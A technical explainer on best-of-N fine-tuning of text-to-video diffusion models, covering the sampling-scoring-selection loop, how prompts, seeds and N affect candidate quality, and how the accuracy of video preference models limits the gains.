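# Best-of-N fine-tuning as an alignment baseline for text-to-video diffusion models

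## What best-of-N fine-tuning is

Best-of-N fine-tuning adapts a generative model to human preferences through supervised learning. A text-to-video model generates several videos for one prompt, a second model scores them, and the highest-scoring video becomes a training example for the first. Over thousands of prompts, the generator shifts towards videos that score well. Researchers use the method to make videos follow their prompts more closely, look better or show less harmful content, aims that the field collectively calls "alignment".

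The second model is the preference model, or reward model. Its developers train it on comparisons in which people, or an AI system standing in for them, picked the better of two videos. It then assigns a single score to any video and its prompt. The N videos generated for a prompt are the candidates, the one with the highest score is the winner, and the generator before fine-tuning is the base model.

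### From prompt to frames

Most open text-to-video models are diffusion models or closely related flow models. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adapt such models after their main training, describes the usual pipeline. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A neural network then starts with a block of random Gaussian noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the prompt's vectors, until the block represents a video.

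The block of noise is much smaller than the finished video because the network works in a latent space, a compressed representation from which a decoder can rebuild the frames. *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model that shrinks height and width by a factor of 8, so a 256 × 256 pixel frame becomes a 32 × 32 grid. Newer models also compress along the time axis. At each step, the network estimates how much of the block is noise, and a sampling procedure removes part of it. *InstructVideo* used 20 steps, or 50 for comparison. Early steps settle the coarse structure and later ones fill in detail. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into frames.

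Training runs the other way. The developer takes an existing video with a caption $c$, compresses it to a latent $z$, mixes in a random amount of noise $\epsilon$, and asks the network to recover that noise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\epsilon,c,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;c,\;t\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

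Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original video remains at noise level $t$. Flow models differ mainly in what the network predicts. In the common "rectified flow" version, the noisy input is $(1-t)z+t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon-z$, which points from the video to the noise. Generation follows this velocity backwards. Either loss needs only a video and its caption, so it works the same way on filmed footage and on videos the model generated. Best-of-N fine-tuning depends on this.

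One prompt can yield many videos because the starting noise is random. A seed, the number that initialises the random generator, fixes that noise. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that flow models use deterministic solvers by default. With such a solver, the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same prompt, seed and settings give the same video. A new seed changes the composition and movement, and sometimes whether the object in the prompt appears at all.

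### The loop

With a generator $G$, a preference model $R$ and a set of prompts, the whole method fits in four lines:

```
1. SAMPLE     for every prompt p, generate v_1 ... v_N with G, using N seeds
2. SCORE      s_i = R(p, v_i)   for i = 1 ... N
3. SELECT     v*(p) = the v_i with the highest s_i
4. FINE-TUNE  train G on all pairs (p, v*(p)) with its usual loss
```

Take an invented prompt, "a child lets go of a red kite on a windy beach", with N = 4:

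| Seed | What the video shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A red kite in the sky, no child | 0.42 |
| 2 | A child releases a red kite, which climbs | 0.71 |
| 3 | A child whose arm melts into the string | 0.18 |
| 4 | A child holds a red kite and never lets go | 0.66 |

The video from seed 2 ranks first, so it goes into the training set with its prompt, just as a real video would with its caption. The other three are discarded. During fine-tuning, the trainer compresses the selected video, adds noise to it and updates the network to remove that noise, exactly as in the original training.

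The score of 0.71 is used only to rank the videos. If the preference model had given the four videos 71, 66, 42 and 18 points, the training set would be identical. The drawback of using only the order is that the near miss from seed 4 contributes as little to training as the melted arm from seed 3. The winner is also only the best of four, so if all the candidates had been bad, the least bad one would still have become a training example.

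A real run repeats this for many prompts. *VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generated four videos for each of 10,000 human-written prompts, which gives 40,000 candidates and at most 10,000 winners.

### Paying at every request, or paying in advance

Best-of-N sampling uses only the first three lines of the loop. It returns the selected video to the user and leaves the generator unchanged, so every new request requires generating and scoring N videos. With N = 4 and 50 denoising steps per video, delivering one video takes 200 steps. Best-of-N fine-tuning does this work once, on the training prompts, in the hope that one video from the new model will be about as good as the best of several from the old one. This can fail because the fine-tuned model has to generalise from other prompts, whereas sampling compares videos generated for the user's own prompt.

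Some evidence on how fine-tuning compares with selection alone comes from still images. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and kept the 4 with the highest reward. Nine raters per prompt compared these with 4 random images. For 46% of the 120 prompts, at least seven raters judged that the selected images matched the text better, and image quality did not suffer. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the generator with reward-weighted regression (RWR), which trains on all candidates and multiplies each one's loss by its reward, and compared the result with the original model plus selection. On matching the text, at least seven raters preferred the fine-tuned model for 20% of prompts and the original model with selection for 10%. On image quality, at least seven preferred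 the fine-tuned model for 3% and the original with selection for 20%.

Fine-tuning therefore improved text matching more than selection did, but it reduced quality, which selection alone had not done. This result applies only loosely to best-of-N fine-tuning, because RWR keeps the lower-scoring samples in the training set at reduced weight. Lee and colleagues still saw a reason to fine-tune, since selection adds computation to every request and doesn't improve the model. Users can also combine the two methods by sampling several outputs from a fine-tuned model and keeping the best.

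### Where the method comes from

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought best-of-N fine-tuning, under that name, to video in *SafeSora*, a dataset paper. They collected human judgments of how helpful and how harmless generated videos are, and used the method to show that the judgments could improve a generator. For the method, they cite *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, a study of language models that write summaries.

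That citation covers the sampling and selection steps of the method, but not the fine-tuning. The 2020 paper describes drawing N summaries, with N as high as 512, scoring them and taking the best, but as an alternative to reinforcement learning, "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". Some of the selected summaries became training data for the reward model after human labelers compared them, but the summarising model never trained on any selected summaries.

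Fine-tuning on selected outputs came later. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model revised its summaries using written human comments, and best-of-N selection chose which revisions to use for fine-tuning. Human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Because the comparison changed both revision and selection, the gain can't be attributed to selection alone.

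The closest precedent for the four-line loop is reward-ranked fine-tuning. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sampled K outputs per prompt, fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward and repeated the cycle, with both language models and image diffusion models. They described this as learning from the best-of-K policy, the step that the summarisation paper lacks. Dai and colleagues do not cite *RAFT*, so readers who follow their citation for a recipe will find the sampling but not the training.

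Later papers sometimes trace the idea to Lee and colleagues instead. Zheng and colleagues, for example, credit them with "Rejection FineTuning", which means training only on the good samples. Lee and colleagues weighted images by reward and filtered none out, but the credit makes sense under Zheng and colleagues' definition. Zheng and colleagues rescale each image's reward to lie between 0 and 1, then add the image to the "positive" set with that probability. For the same prompt, an image with a rescaled reward of 0.9 therefore has, on average, three times the influence of one with 0.3, just as it would under reward weighting. Neither method keeps only the best image.

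### One method under several names, and one name for several methods

The label "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, is the most confusing because papers use it for different methods. Liu and colleagues use it for training on the winners alone, which is best-of-N fine-tuning with N = 4. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses it for reward-weighted regression on the top 10 of 100 images. Other papers use it for training on data that the generator did not help produce.

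| Name | Source | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N fine-tuning | Dai and colleagues | The highest-scoring videos for each prompt |
| Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) | Dong and colleagues | The best of K outputs, over repeated rounds |
| Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) | Zheng and colleagues | A "positive" set that favours high rewards |
| SFT | Liu and colleagues | The winner of four videos |
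| SFT | *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* | The top 10 of 100 images, weighted by reward |
| SFT | Dong and colleagues | Preferred answers from an existing set of human comparisons |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Li and colleagues | Any labelled or structured data, such as editing instructions or camera paths |

Li and colleagues have a separate category, self-training, for models that learn from their own filtered samples, and best-of-N fine-tuning fits better there by their definitions. When a results table has a row marked "SFT", readers therefore have to check where the training videos came from and whether a score was used to select them, weight them, or neither. "Chosen-only" training is a clearer label because it at least implies that some videos were rejected and left out of training.

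### Why researchers treat it as a baseline

Best-of-N fine-tuning is very simple compared with direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DPO trains on pairs of videos, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each sample's reward with the average for a group of samples from the same prompt, and makes the above-average samples more likely.

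DPO and GRPO train a model to make preferred outputs more likely, which is difficult with diffusion models. A language model can compute the probability of any text it writes, but for a diffusion model the probability of a finished video is generally intractable, as Li and colleagues explain. Diffusion versions of DPO therefore use denoising errors in place of probabilities. Versions of GRPO treat each denoising step as a separate decision with its own probability. That requires fresh randomness at each step, and Zheng and colleagues object that it rules out the efficient deterministic solvers. Adapting known methods to flow models also takes some theory. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) devotes an appendix section to derivations and proofs for its methods, including Flow-DPO and Flow-RWR. Best-of-N fine-tuning doesn't require the probability of a video. It can generate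 candidates with any solver, and it uses the same loss that the base model's developers used.

Another family of methods sends gradients from the reward model back into the generator, so that each update moves it toward higher-scoring videos. Yuan and colleagues did this with HPSv2, a preference model for still images, and passed the gradient through only the last denoising step to save computation. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) takes its gradients from a frozen vision-language model that answers questions about the video. Both approaches require a scorer that the developer can differentiate, whereas best-of-N fine-tuning requires only a ranking, which can come from a commercial model accessed through an API or from human raters.

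Best-of-N fine-tuning is a natural baseline because it is simple, and a more elaborate method ought to beat it. Liu and colleagues make an unusually direct comparison. Their version of DPO trains on the best and the worst of four candidates, while their SFT baseline trains on the best alone. If DPO did no better, the rejected videos and the added complexity would have brought no benefit. Dai and colleagues use "baseline" in a weaker sense. They did not compare methods, and they called theirs a basic algorithm whose sole purpose was to verify that the data were valid.

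Best-of-N fine-tuning is simple, but it can fail. Zheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning an image model on the positive samples alone led to collapse in their experiments. Beating a collapsed baseline is very weak evidence for a rival method, so the baseline run needs as much care as the method being tested.

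## Generating the candidates: prompts, seeds and the size of N

Selection can find a good video only if the generator produced one, and it has no benefit when all N candidates are equally good. Before generating candidates, a developer has to decide which prompts to use and how many, how the candidates for each prompt will differ, and how large N should be.

### Which prompts, and how many

The training prompts should resemble the prompts that users write, because the fine-tuned model has to generalize from one to the other. Liu and colleagues took their 10,000 prompts from VidProM, a collection of prompts that people wrote for text-to-video models. They generated the candidates with the model they wanted to improve.

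Liu and colleagues also tried smaller prompt sets and evaluated the results with VBench, an automatic benchmark that scores text-to-video models on 16 dimensions and combines these into a quality score, a semantic score and a total. The base model, VideoCrafter2, had a total of 80.44. Training on a quarter of the prompts gave 80.21, on half 80.83 and on all of them 81.93. They attribute the improvement to better generalisation from a broader range of prompts, and expect still more data to help. These runs used DPO, so they are only indirect evidence for best-of-N fine-tuning, but the explanation doesn't depend on the loss.

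Prompts also differ in difficulty. The most careful test of whether this matters used a language model that solved counting problems. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained the model with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps every correct answer instead of the single best one. The model first tried each problem eight times, and a problem counted as easy if at least six answers were correct and hard if at most one was. Training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty led to 69.6% accuracy on new problems, compared with 65.9% after training on 100 easy ones. The model scored 67.3% before fine-tuning, so training on the mixed set was not clearly better than no fine-tuning.

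Chaudhry then removed the problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts or in none, which left 73 of the mixed 100. Accuracy fell to 66.9%. Repeating an evaluation on a different machine could shift the result by up to 2.3 points, so Chaudhry concludes only that this filtering did not help.

In that experiment, hard problems made up 34 of the mixed 100 but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter, because the model rarely solved them. Best-of-N fine-tuning avoids this imbalance by taking exactly one winner per prompt, but this also means it keeps the least bad candidate when the model always fails. Five of the 100 problems had no correct answer in 192 attempts. Chaudhry's filter left them out, whereas best-of-N selection would have kept one failure for each unless the developer had also set a minimum score.

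### Making the candidates differ

The simplest way to get different videos is to change only the seed. All candidates then share one prompt and one set of sampler settings, so the ranking compares only the videos.

In current models, a new seed often changes the video only a little, though the amount depends on the model. In *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025) had people rate, on a five-point scale, the diversity of four clips generated from the same prompt. Two open generators, Wan2.1 and CogVideoX, averaged 3.10 and 2.55 respectively. The measured diversity of a set of Wan2.1 videos soon levelled off as more were added.

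A language model can also rewrite the prompt differently for each candidate. Dai and colleagues' prompt refiner in SafeSora is a rewriter, though rewriting does not by itself produce variety. Kazimi and colleagues generated 20 videos for each of 200 prompts and compared several rewriters, using two measures of how much the frames vary:

| Prompts given to Wan2.1 | Variety of content | Variety of appearance |
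|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.76 | 39.70 |
| Rewritten by GPT-5, a general language model | 16.71 | 29.27 |
| Rewritten by Prompt-A-Video, which aims at quality | 15.72 | 24.10 |
| Rewritten by a model trained for diversity | 31.95 | 49.09 |

Ordinary prompt rewriting made the videos more alike, possibly because a detailed prompt fixes the setting, lighting and camera angle, which would otherwise vary with the seed. Kazimi and colleagues trained their own rewriter to avoid this. One reward measured how much each new prompt added to a reference set of varied prompts, and a second measured how close it stayed to the user's request. In use, the rewriter generates each prompt with its earlier ones as input.

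If prompts are rewritten before generation, the preference model should still score every candidate against the original prompt. Otherwise a video could win by following a rewrite that had drifted from what the user asked for. Rewriting also makes it unclear whether a winner scored well because of its wording or its seed. *ProactGen* (2026), which trains a language model to choose clarifying questions before the generator makes a video, starts all candidates in a group from the same noise so that a lucky seed can't make a useless question look valuable. Best-of-N fine-tuning has no reason to fix the noise, because it trains on the winning video itself, and a good video is a useful example even if its quality came from the seed.

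Sampler settings are another source of variation. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. Kazimi and colleagues tried six values from 2 to 12 with Wan2.1 and found no steady trend in diversity, although developers often expect lower values to give more variety. The videos matched the prompt best at about 6 to 8. Some models that need only a few denoising steps also respond to the noise level that the network receives as input. In *Uncertainty DMD* (2026), changing only this value produced noticeably different first-step predictions from the same initial noise and prompt.

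Mixing settings within one group of candidates has a drawback, however. If one guidance scale gives better videos on almost every prompt, the ranking will mostly select that scale. The developer could have found it with a short test and used it for all N candidates.

### Few-step models produce narrower sets

Generating tens of thousands of videos is slow, which makes distilled models attractive. Distillation trains a student model to produce in about four steps what its teacher produces in 50. *SparkDiffusion* (2026) combined distillation with other shortcuts and cut the time to generate a video with the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 from 4,769 seconds to 18 on one RTX 5090 graphics card.

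The students' videos differ less from seed to seed. Three research groups measured this on Wan2.1, each with its own prompts and features, so the numbers are comparable only within a row:

| Measurement | Seeds per prompt | Teacher | Few-step versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B, difference between videos | 5 | 0.125 | 0.075 to 0.087 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, difference between videos | 8 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
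| Wan2.1-1.3B, difference between videos | 8 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, distance between final camera positions | 8 | 30.6 | 9.1 |

The first row comes from *SparkDiffusion*, the second from *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Camera movement was affected most, and the usual quality scores did not reflect this. In the *Data-Forcing Distillation* test, the student averaged 0.901 over the VBench quality dimensions, marginally higher than the teacher's 0.899.

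Chen and colleagues blame the training objective. The common form of distillation penalises a student for making videos that the teacher would rarely make, but not for ceasing to make some of the videos that the teacher would.

Tang and colleagues traced much of the loss of diversity to the first denoising step. In a four-step image model, they used the teacher for the first step and the student for the other three. Diversity rose from 0.21 to 0.31, above the teacher's 0.27. They then trained a small correction that acts only in the first step. On Wan2.1-1.3B, it brought seed diversity from 0.34 back up to 0.43, but the image quality score fell from 0.698 to 0.675 and prompt alignment by about 2%.

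Fine-tuning a teacher on the winning candidates from its student also risks narrowing the teacher's range, because the student's outputs are less varied.

### The diminishing return from a larger N

Suppose that the scores for prompt $p$ roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. The expected score of the winner is then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le N}s_i\Big]=\mu_p+e_N\,\sigma_p,\qquad e_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

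where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $e_N$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N candidates exceeds the average one.

| N | $e_N$ | Gain per added candidate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.04 |

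Each doubling of N doubles the compute needed for generation but adds a smaller gain than the previous doubling. Four candidates give 58% of the gain from sixteen. The gain keeps growing with N, but very slowly, because $e_N$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

The spread of scores within a prompt also matters because it multiplies the whole gain in the formula. If the seeds give nearly identical videos, no practical N makes up for it. For example, suppose the candidates for each of two prompts average 0.50. For a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.20, the best of two candidates has an expected score of 0.61. For one with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of sixteen reaches only 0.54.

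The same formula gives a rough idea of whether distilled candidates are worth generating. If the spread of scores shrinks by a third, as seed diversity did in Tang and colleagues' test, the student would need about ten candidates to match the gain from four of the teacher's. Ten videos at 4 steps each take 40 steps in total, compared with 200 for four videos at 50 steps each. The calculation assumes that the student's average video is as good as the teacher's, and that score spread shrinks as much as seed diversity. The second assumption may not hold, since videos can look very different and still deserve the same score.

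A normal distribution poorly describes prompts on which a video either succeeds or fails. If each candidate succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of N succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. For $q$ = 5%, that is 19% with four candidates and 56% with sixteen, so a large N can be worth the extra compute on difficult prompts. If $q$ is zero, increasing N doesn't help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, which improves qualities that the base model already produces in some samples.

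### What the published tests of N show

In tests of selection without fine-tuning, more candidates gave modest gains. *FIRM-Video* (2026) used a preference model to choose among videos from LaVie, an older open generator. The VBench total of the chosen videos rose from 80.36 to 80.97 as N increased to 16, where it was 1.03 points higher than for videos picked at random. Similar gains may not extend to every generator. *VideoScore2* (2025) ran its best-of-five test on six models of moderate or poor quality and left out very strong ones "to highlight the BoN effect".

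Liu and colleagues tested N with training. They first measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among N videos from VideoCrafter2, and found that it widened as N grew. That is what the normal model predicts, with an expected gap of $2e_N$ standard deviations. They then trained the model on data made with two, three or four candidates per prompt:

| N | VBench total | Quality | Semantic |
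|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.89 | 82.78 | 73.32 |
| 3 | 81.51 | 82.99 | 75.60 |
| 4 | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 |

These results are weaker evidence for a larger N than they seem, because the runs also used DPO. A larger N gives DPO both a better winner and a worse loser, whereas best-of-N fine-tuning benefits only from the better winner.

The numbers are also doubtful. In the December 2024 version of the paper, all three VBench scores for N = 2 and N = 3 match, to the second decimal, the scores for two values of $\alpha$, the parameter that controls how much extra weight rare pairs receive. The scores from PickScore, a separate preference model, differ. Two training runs are very unlikely to agree so exactly on VBench, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. The trend is worth checking against the version published at CVPR 2025 before relying on it.

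### Whether to drop prompts with similar candidates

Discarding prompts whose candidates score almost the same can hurt performance, even if selecting among those candidates gains little. When Liu and colleagues removed the pairs with the smallest score gap between best and worst, performance fell with every cut. After they removed the 75% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the total score was 80.08, below the base model's 80.44. They suggest that removing pairs also removed prompts, which made the training data less diverse and left the model to handle many prompts unlike any it had seen.

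Their test with fewer prompts makes it possible to check this explanation:

| Share of the data kept | Total when keeping the most distinct pairs | Total when using fewer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.93 | 81.93 |
| 75% | 81.42 | not tested |
| 50% | 81.29 | 80.83 |
| 25% | 80.08 | 80.21 |

The most distinct pairs did somewhat better than a simple reduction in prompts with half the data, but no better with a quarter. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing prompts, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Chaudhry's result is consistent with this, since removing problems with uniform outcomes did not help there either.

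Neither result comes from best-of-N fine-tuning on video, where keeping such prompts should do little harm. When four candidates are equally good, the winner is a typical video from the base model, so training on it mostly reinforces what the model already does.

The scorer can also cause a small gap between scores. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), HPSv2.1 and CLIP (a model that measures how well an image matches a text) give extremely similar scores to images from the same prompt and miss subtle differences between them. Best-of-N selection would still pick the highest-scoring image from such a set, even though it may not be better than the others.

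### Dividing a fixed number of videos

With a budget of 40,000 videos, a developer can use 20,000 prompts with two candidates each, 10,000 with four, or 2,500 with sixteen. Using more candidates per prompt gives better winners but narrower coverage, because there are fewer prompts. Liu and colleagues' ablations include two ways of dividing 20,000 videos. Using 5,000 prompts with four candidates each gave a VBench total of 80.83, and 10,000 prompts with two gave 80.89. The difference is negligible and the second figure is one of the doubtful ones, so the comparison favours neither split.

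A small trial gives a better answer for a particular generator and preference model. The developer generates 16 videos for each of 100 prompts (1,600 videos, or 4% of the budget), scores them, and calculates the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. The developer can then see what N = 4 would have achieved by repeatedly drawing four of the 16 scores at random and noting the highest each time. If the best of four comes close to the best of 16, the rest of the budget should go to more prompts. If the scores barely differ, watching a few of the sets will show whether the videos are alike or the preference model gives similar scores to different videos.

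## Ranking the candidates with a preference model

The gain of 1.03 standard deviations from choosing the best of four candidates is in the preference model's score. Quality improves by the same amount only if the model ranks videos as people would, and the published accuracies fall well short of that. The generator then learns from the top-ranked videos, including those the model ranked first by mistake.

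### How a preference model learns from pairs

Most recent video preference models start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images or video together with text and normally outputs text. The developer adds a small layer, the scoring head, that turns the network's internal representation into a numerical score. The developer then trains the network on human comparisons of videos made for the same prompt until it usually gives the preferred video the higher score.

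The usual objective is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer video A to video B, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the human choice:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log P(\text{winner}\succ\text{loser})$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred video scores 2 points higher than the other, and the loss rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

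The loss depends only on the difference between two videos' scores, so adding 10 points to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which compares candidates for the same prompt. But it weakens the case for using a single minimum score across all prompts, because training never compared videos made for different prompts.

A developer could instead ask people to rate each video alone and train the network to predict the rating. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* compares the two approaches with labels from the same annotators. Training on pairs gave higher accuracy at every dataset size, probably because annotators can often choose between two videos even when they would rate both 4 out of 5.

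### VideoReward, a documented example

VideoReward, the preference model from that paper, is small by current standards. It builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on eight A800 graphics cards. For the training data, they generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 text-to-video models, then formed 182,000 triplets, each with one prompt and two videos from different models. Annotators compared the videos separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well a video matches its prompt), and could declare a tie.

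The network receives two frames per second at about 448 × 448 pixels, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. Sampling at a fixed rate worked better for judging motion than taking a fixed number of frames, especially when clips differed in length. But a brief distortion, such as an arm that melts and recovers within a third of a second, can fall between two sampled frames, and the score will not reflect it.

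The order of the input also affects the scores. If a reward model produces all its scores at the end of the input, the same video can get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. VideoReward puts the video first, then the positions for the visual and motion scores, then the prompt, and finally the position for the text-alignment score. The visual and motion scores can't depend on the prompt because their positions come before it.

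To learn from ties, the developers extended the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter $\theta$ greater than 1:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)$$

With $\theta$ set to 5, two videos with equal scores have a 67% chance of a tie, and a video needs a lead of 1.6 points before it is more likely than not to win. The plain model often gave clearly different scores to videos that people had called equal, whereas the extended model brought those differences close to zero. This makes it easier to recognise when a small lead in best-of-N selection is not a real one.

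The developers measured the effect of these choices on VideoGen-RewardBench, their own set of 26,500 human-labelled pairs:

| Version of the model | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts individual ratings | 70.16% | 58.39% |
| Bradley-Terry | 72.58% | 61.22% |
| Bradley-Terry with ties | 73.39% | 61.50% |
| The same, with separate positions for the scores | 73.59% | 61.26% |

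Accuracy without ties counts only the pairs for which people had a preference. Accuracy with ties adds "tie" as a third answer, which makes the task harder. All the changes together added about three points. The tie term helped most on visual quality, where accuracy with ties rose from 52.33% to 60.52%.

### Preference models go out of date

The choice of scorer made a much larger difference. VideoReward's developers also tested three other scorers, and included GenAI-Bench, a benchmark made up mostly of two-second clips from older generators. These are the accuracies without ties:

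| Scorer | GenAI-Bench, older videos | VideoGen-RewardBench, newer videos |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.84% | 50.30% |
| VideoScore | 71.69% | 50.22% |
| LiFT | 58.39% | 57.26% |
| VisionReward | 72.41% | 67.59% |
| VideoReward | 72.89% | 73.59% |

VideoScore was almost as accurate as VideoReward on the older videos but no better than chance on the newer ones. Its training data came mainly from early generators, which produced short, low-resolution videos. A developer who chose VideoScore for its GenAI-Bench result and then used it to rank videos from a newer generator would, in effect, have been choosing at random.

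The comparison somewhat favours VideoReward, since its developers built the newer benchmark. On GenAI-Bench they used only VideoReward's text-alignment score, because the benchmark's older videos looked too different from its training data. The figures are also from 2025, and the newest generator in VideoReward's training data dates from September 2024, so VideoReward may now have the same problem as VideoScore.

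### Image scorers, benchmark metrics and general models as judges

Some developers use a preference model for still images, such as HPSv2 or PickScore, and average its scores over the frames. This takes little compute, but the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip played backwards gets the same score as the original. Movement can also lower a video's score. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that a frame-by-frame measure of beauty matched ratings from Google's Gemini less well when the prompt called for a lot of motion. The paper suggests that motion blur and sudden changes in composition lower the scores of individual frames.

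Ranking candidates with the automatic metrics in VBench is another option that takes little compute. Each metric measures one property, such as smoothness or subject consistency, so a single metric is a poor proxy for overall preference. Selecting winners with VBench metrics also makes VBench a biased test of the fine-tuned model.

A general vision-language model can rate videos without preference training. The developer gives it the prompt and a video and asks for a rating. However, coarse ratings cause ties. LiFT rates videos from 1 to 3 and often gave both videos in a pair the same score.

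*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gets a finer score from the same kind of model. Its scorer receives a prompt, two outputs and a question asking whether the second output is better. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Counting each candidate's wins over all pairs gives a ranking, but this takes 6 comparisons for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. A version that scores one output at a time avoids this growth.

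The size of the scorer mattered more than its format. Reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter scorer gave the image generator Seedream 3.0 a human-rated text-matching score of 80.7 with a conventional scoring head, 81.0 with the "yes" probability and 81.6 with pairwise comparison. Increasing the scorer from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters raised the score from 74.9 to 84.8. For video, Wu and colleagues measured the share of comparisons the new model won minus the share it lost, which rose from 28 to 49 percentage points over the same range of scorer sizes.

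Reinforcement learning optimizes harder against a scorer than selection does, so those gains may not carry over to best-of-N. In a test closer to best-of-N, Wu and colleagues used the scorer to discard weak candidates during image generation, without changing the generator. The text-matching score was 74.1 without a scorer, 75.1 with the smallest scorer and 80.5 with the largest.

Their results also show that a scorer's accuracy on pairs similar to its training data can be misleading. On held-out image pairs of this kind, the 4-billion-parameter scorer was less accurate than the 2-billion one (65.37% compared with 69.36%), but it led to better images. It was more accurate than the 2-billion scorer on pairs from other datasets, which matched the ranking by image quality.

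Specialised judges exist as well. Cosmos-Reason1 is an NVIDIA model for reasoning about the physical world, and Jang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Video Sampling*, used its 7-billion-parameter version to select robot videos. For each prompt and starting image, they generated four videos and kept the one that Cosmos-Reason1 scored as least likely to contain an anomaly. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the robot had grasped the object:

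| Generator | One video | One video, twice the computation | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 79.2% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Wan2.2 | 77.3% | 83.1% | 80.5% |

The test had 155 prompts about grasping, so selection added roughly eight successful videos for one generator and five for the other. Doubling the computation for a single video added about nine for Wan2.2 and lost one for Cosmos-Predict2.5. Differences this small could easily change with new seeds. Jang and colleagues also tested their own method, which refines a video while generating it. It did better than selection with both generators and used less than half the computation.

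### What scorer error costs

A simple model can turn pairwise accuracy into an estimate of the quality lost. Suppose that, among the candidates for one prompt, the true quality and the score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. For two random candidates, the difference in quality and the difference in score also have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both differences have the same sign is the pairwise agreement $a$:

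$$a=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho=\sin\big(\pi(a-0.5)\big)$$

The winner scores $e_N$ standard deviations above the average candidate, where $e_N$ is the expected maximum from the previous section. On average, only a fraction $\rho$ of this lead carries over to quality, so the expected gain in quality is $\rho\,e_N$ standard deviations.

Dai and colleagues' reward model in SafeSora agreed with human choices on 65.29% of pairs, which gives $\rho$ = 0.46. At N = 4, the true gain is then about 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer would gain 0.56 from only two candidates.

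| Pairwise agreement | Correlation | True gain, N = 4 | True gain, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 65.29% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 73.59% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 |

A better scorer can greatly reduce the number of candidates needed for a given gain. Choosing among four candidates with a scorer at 73.59% agreement gives a larger gain than choosing among sixteen with one at 60%.

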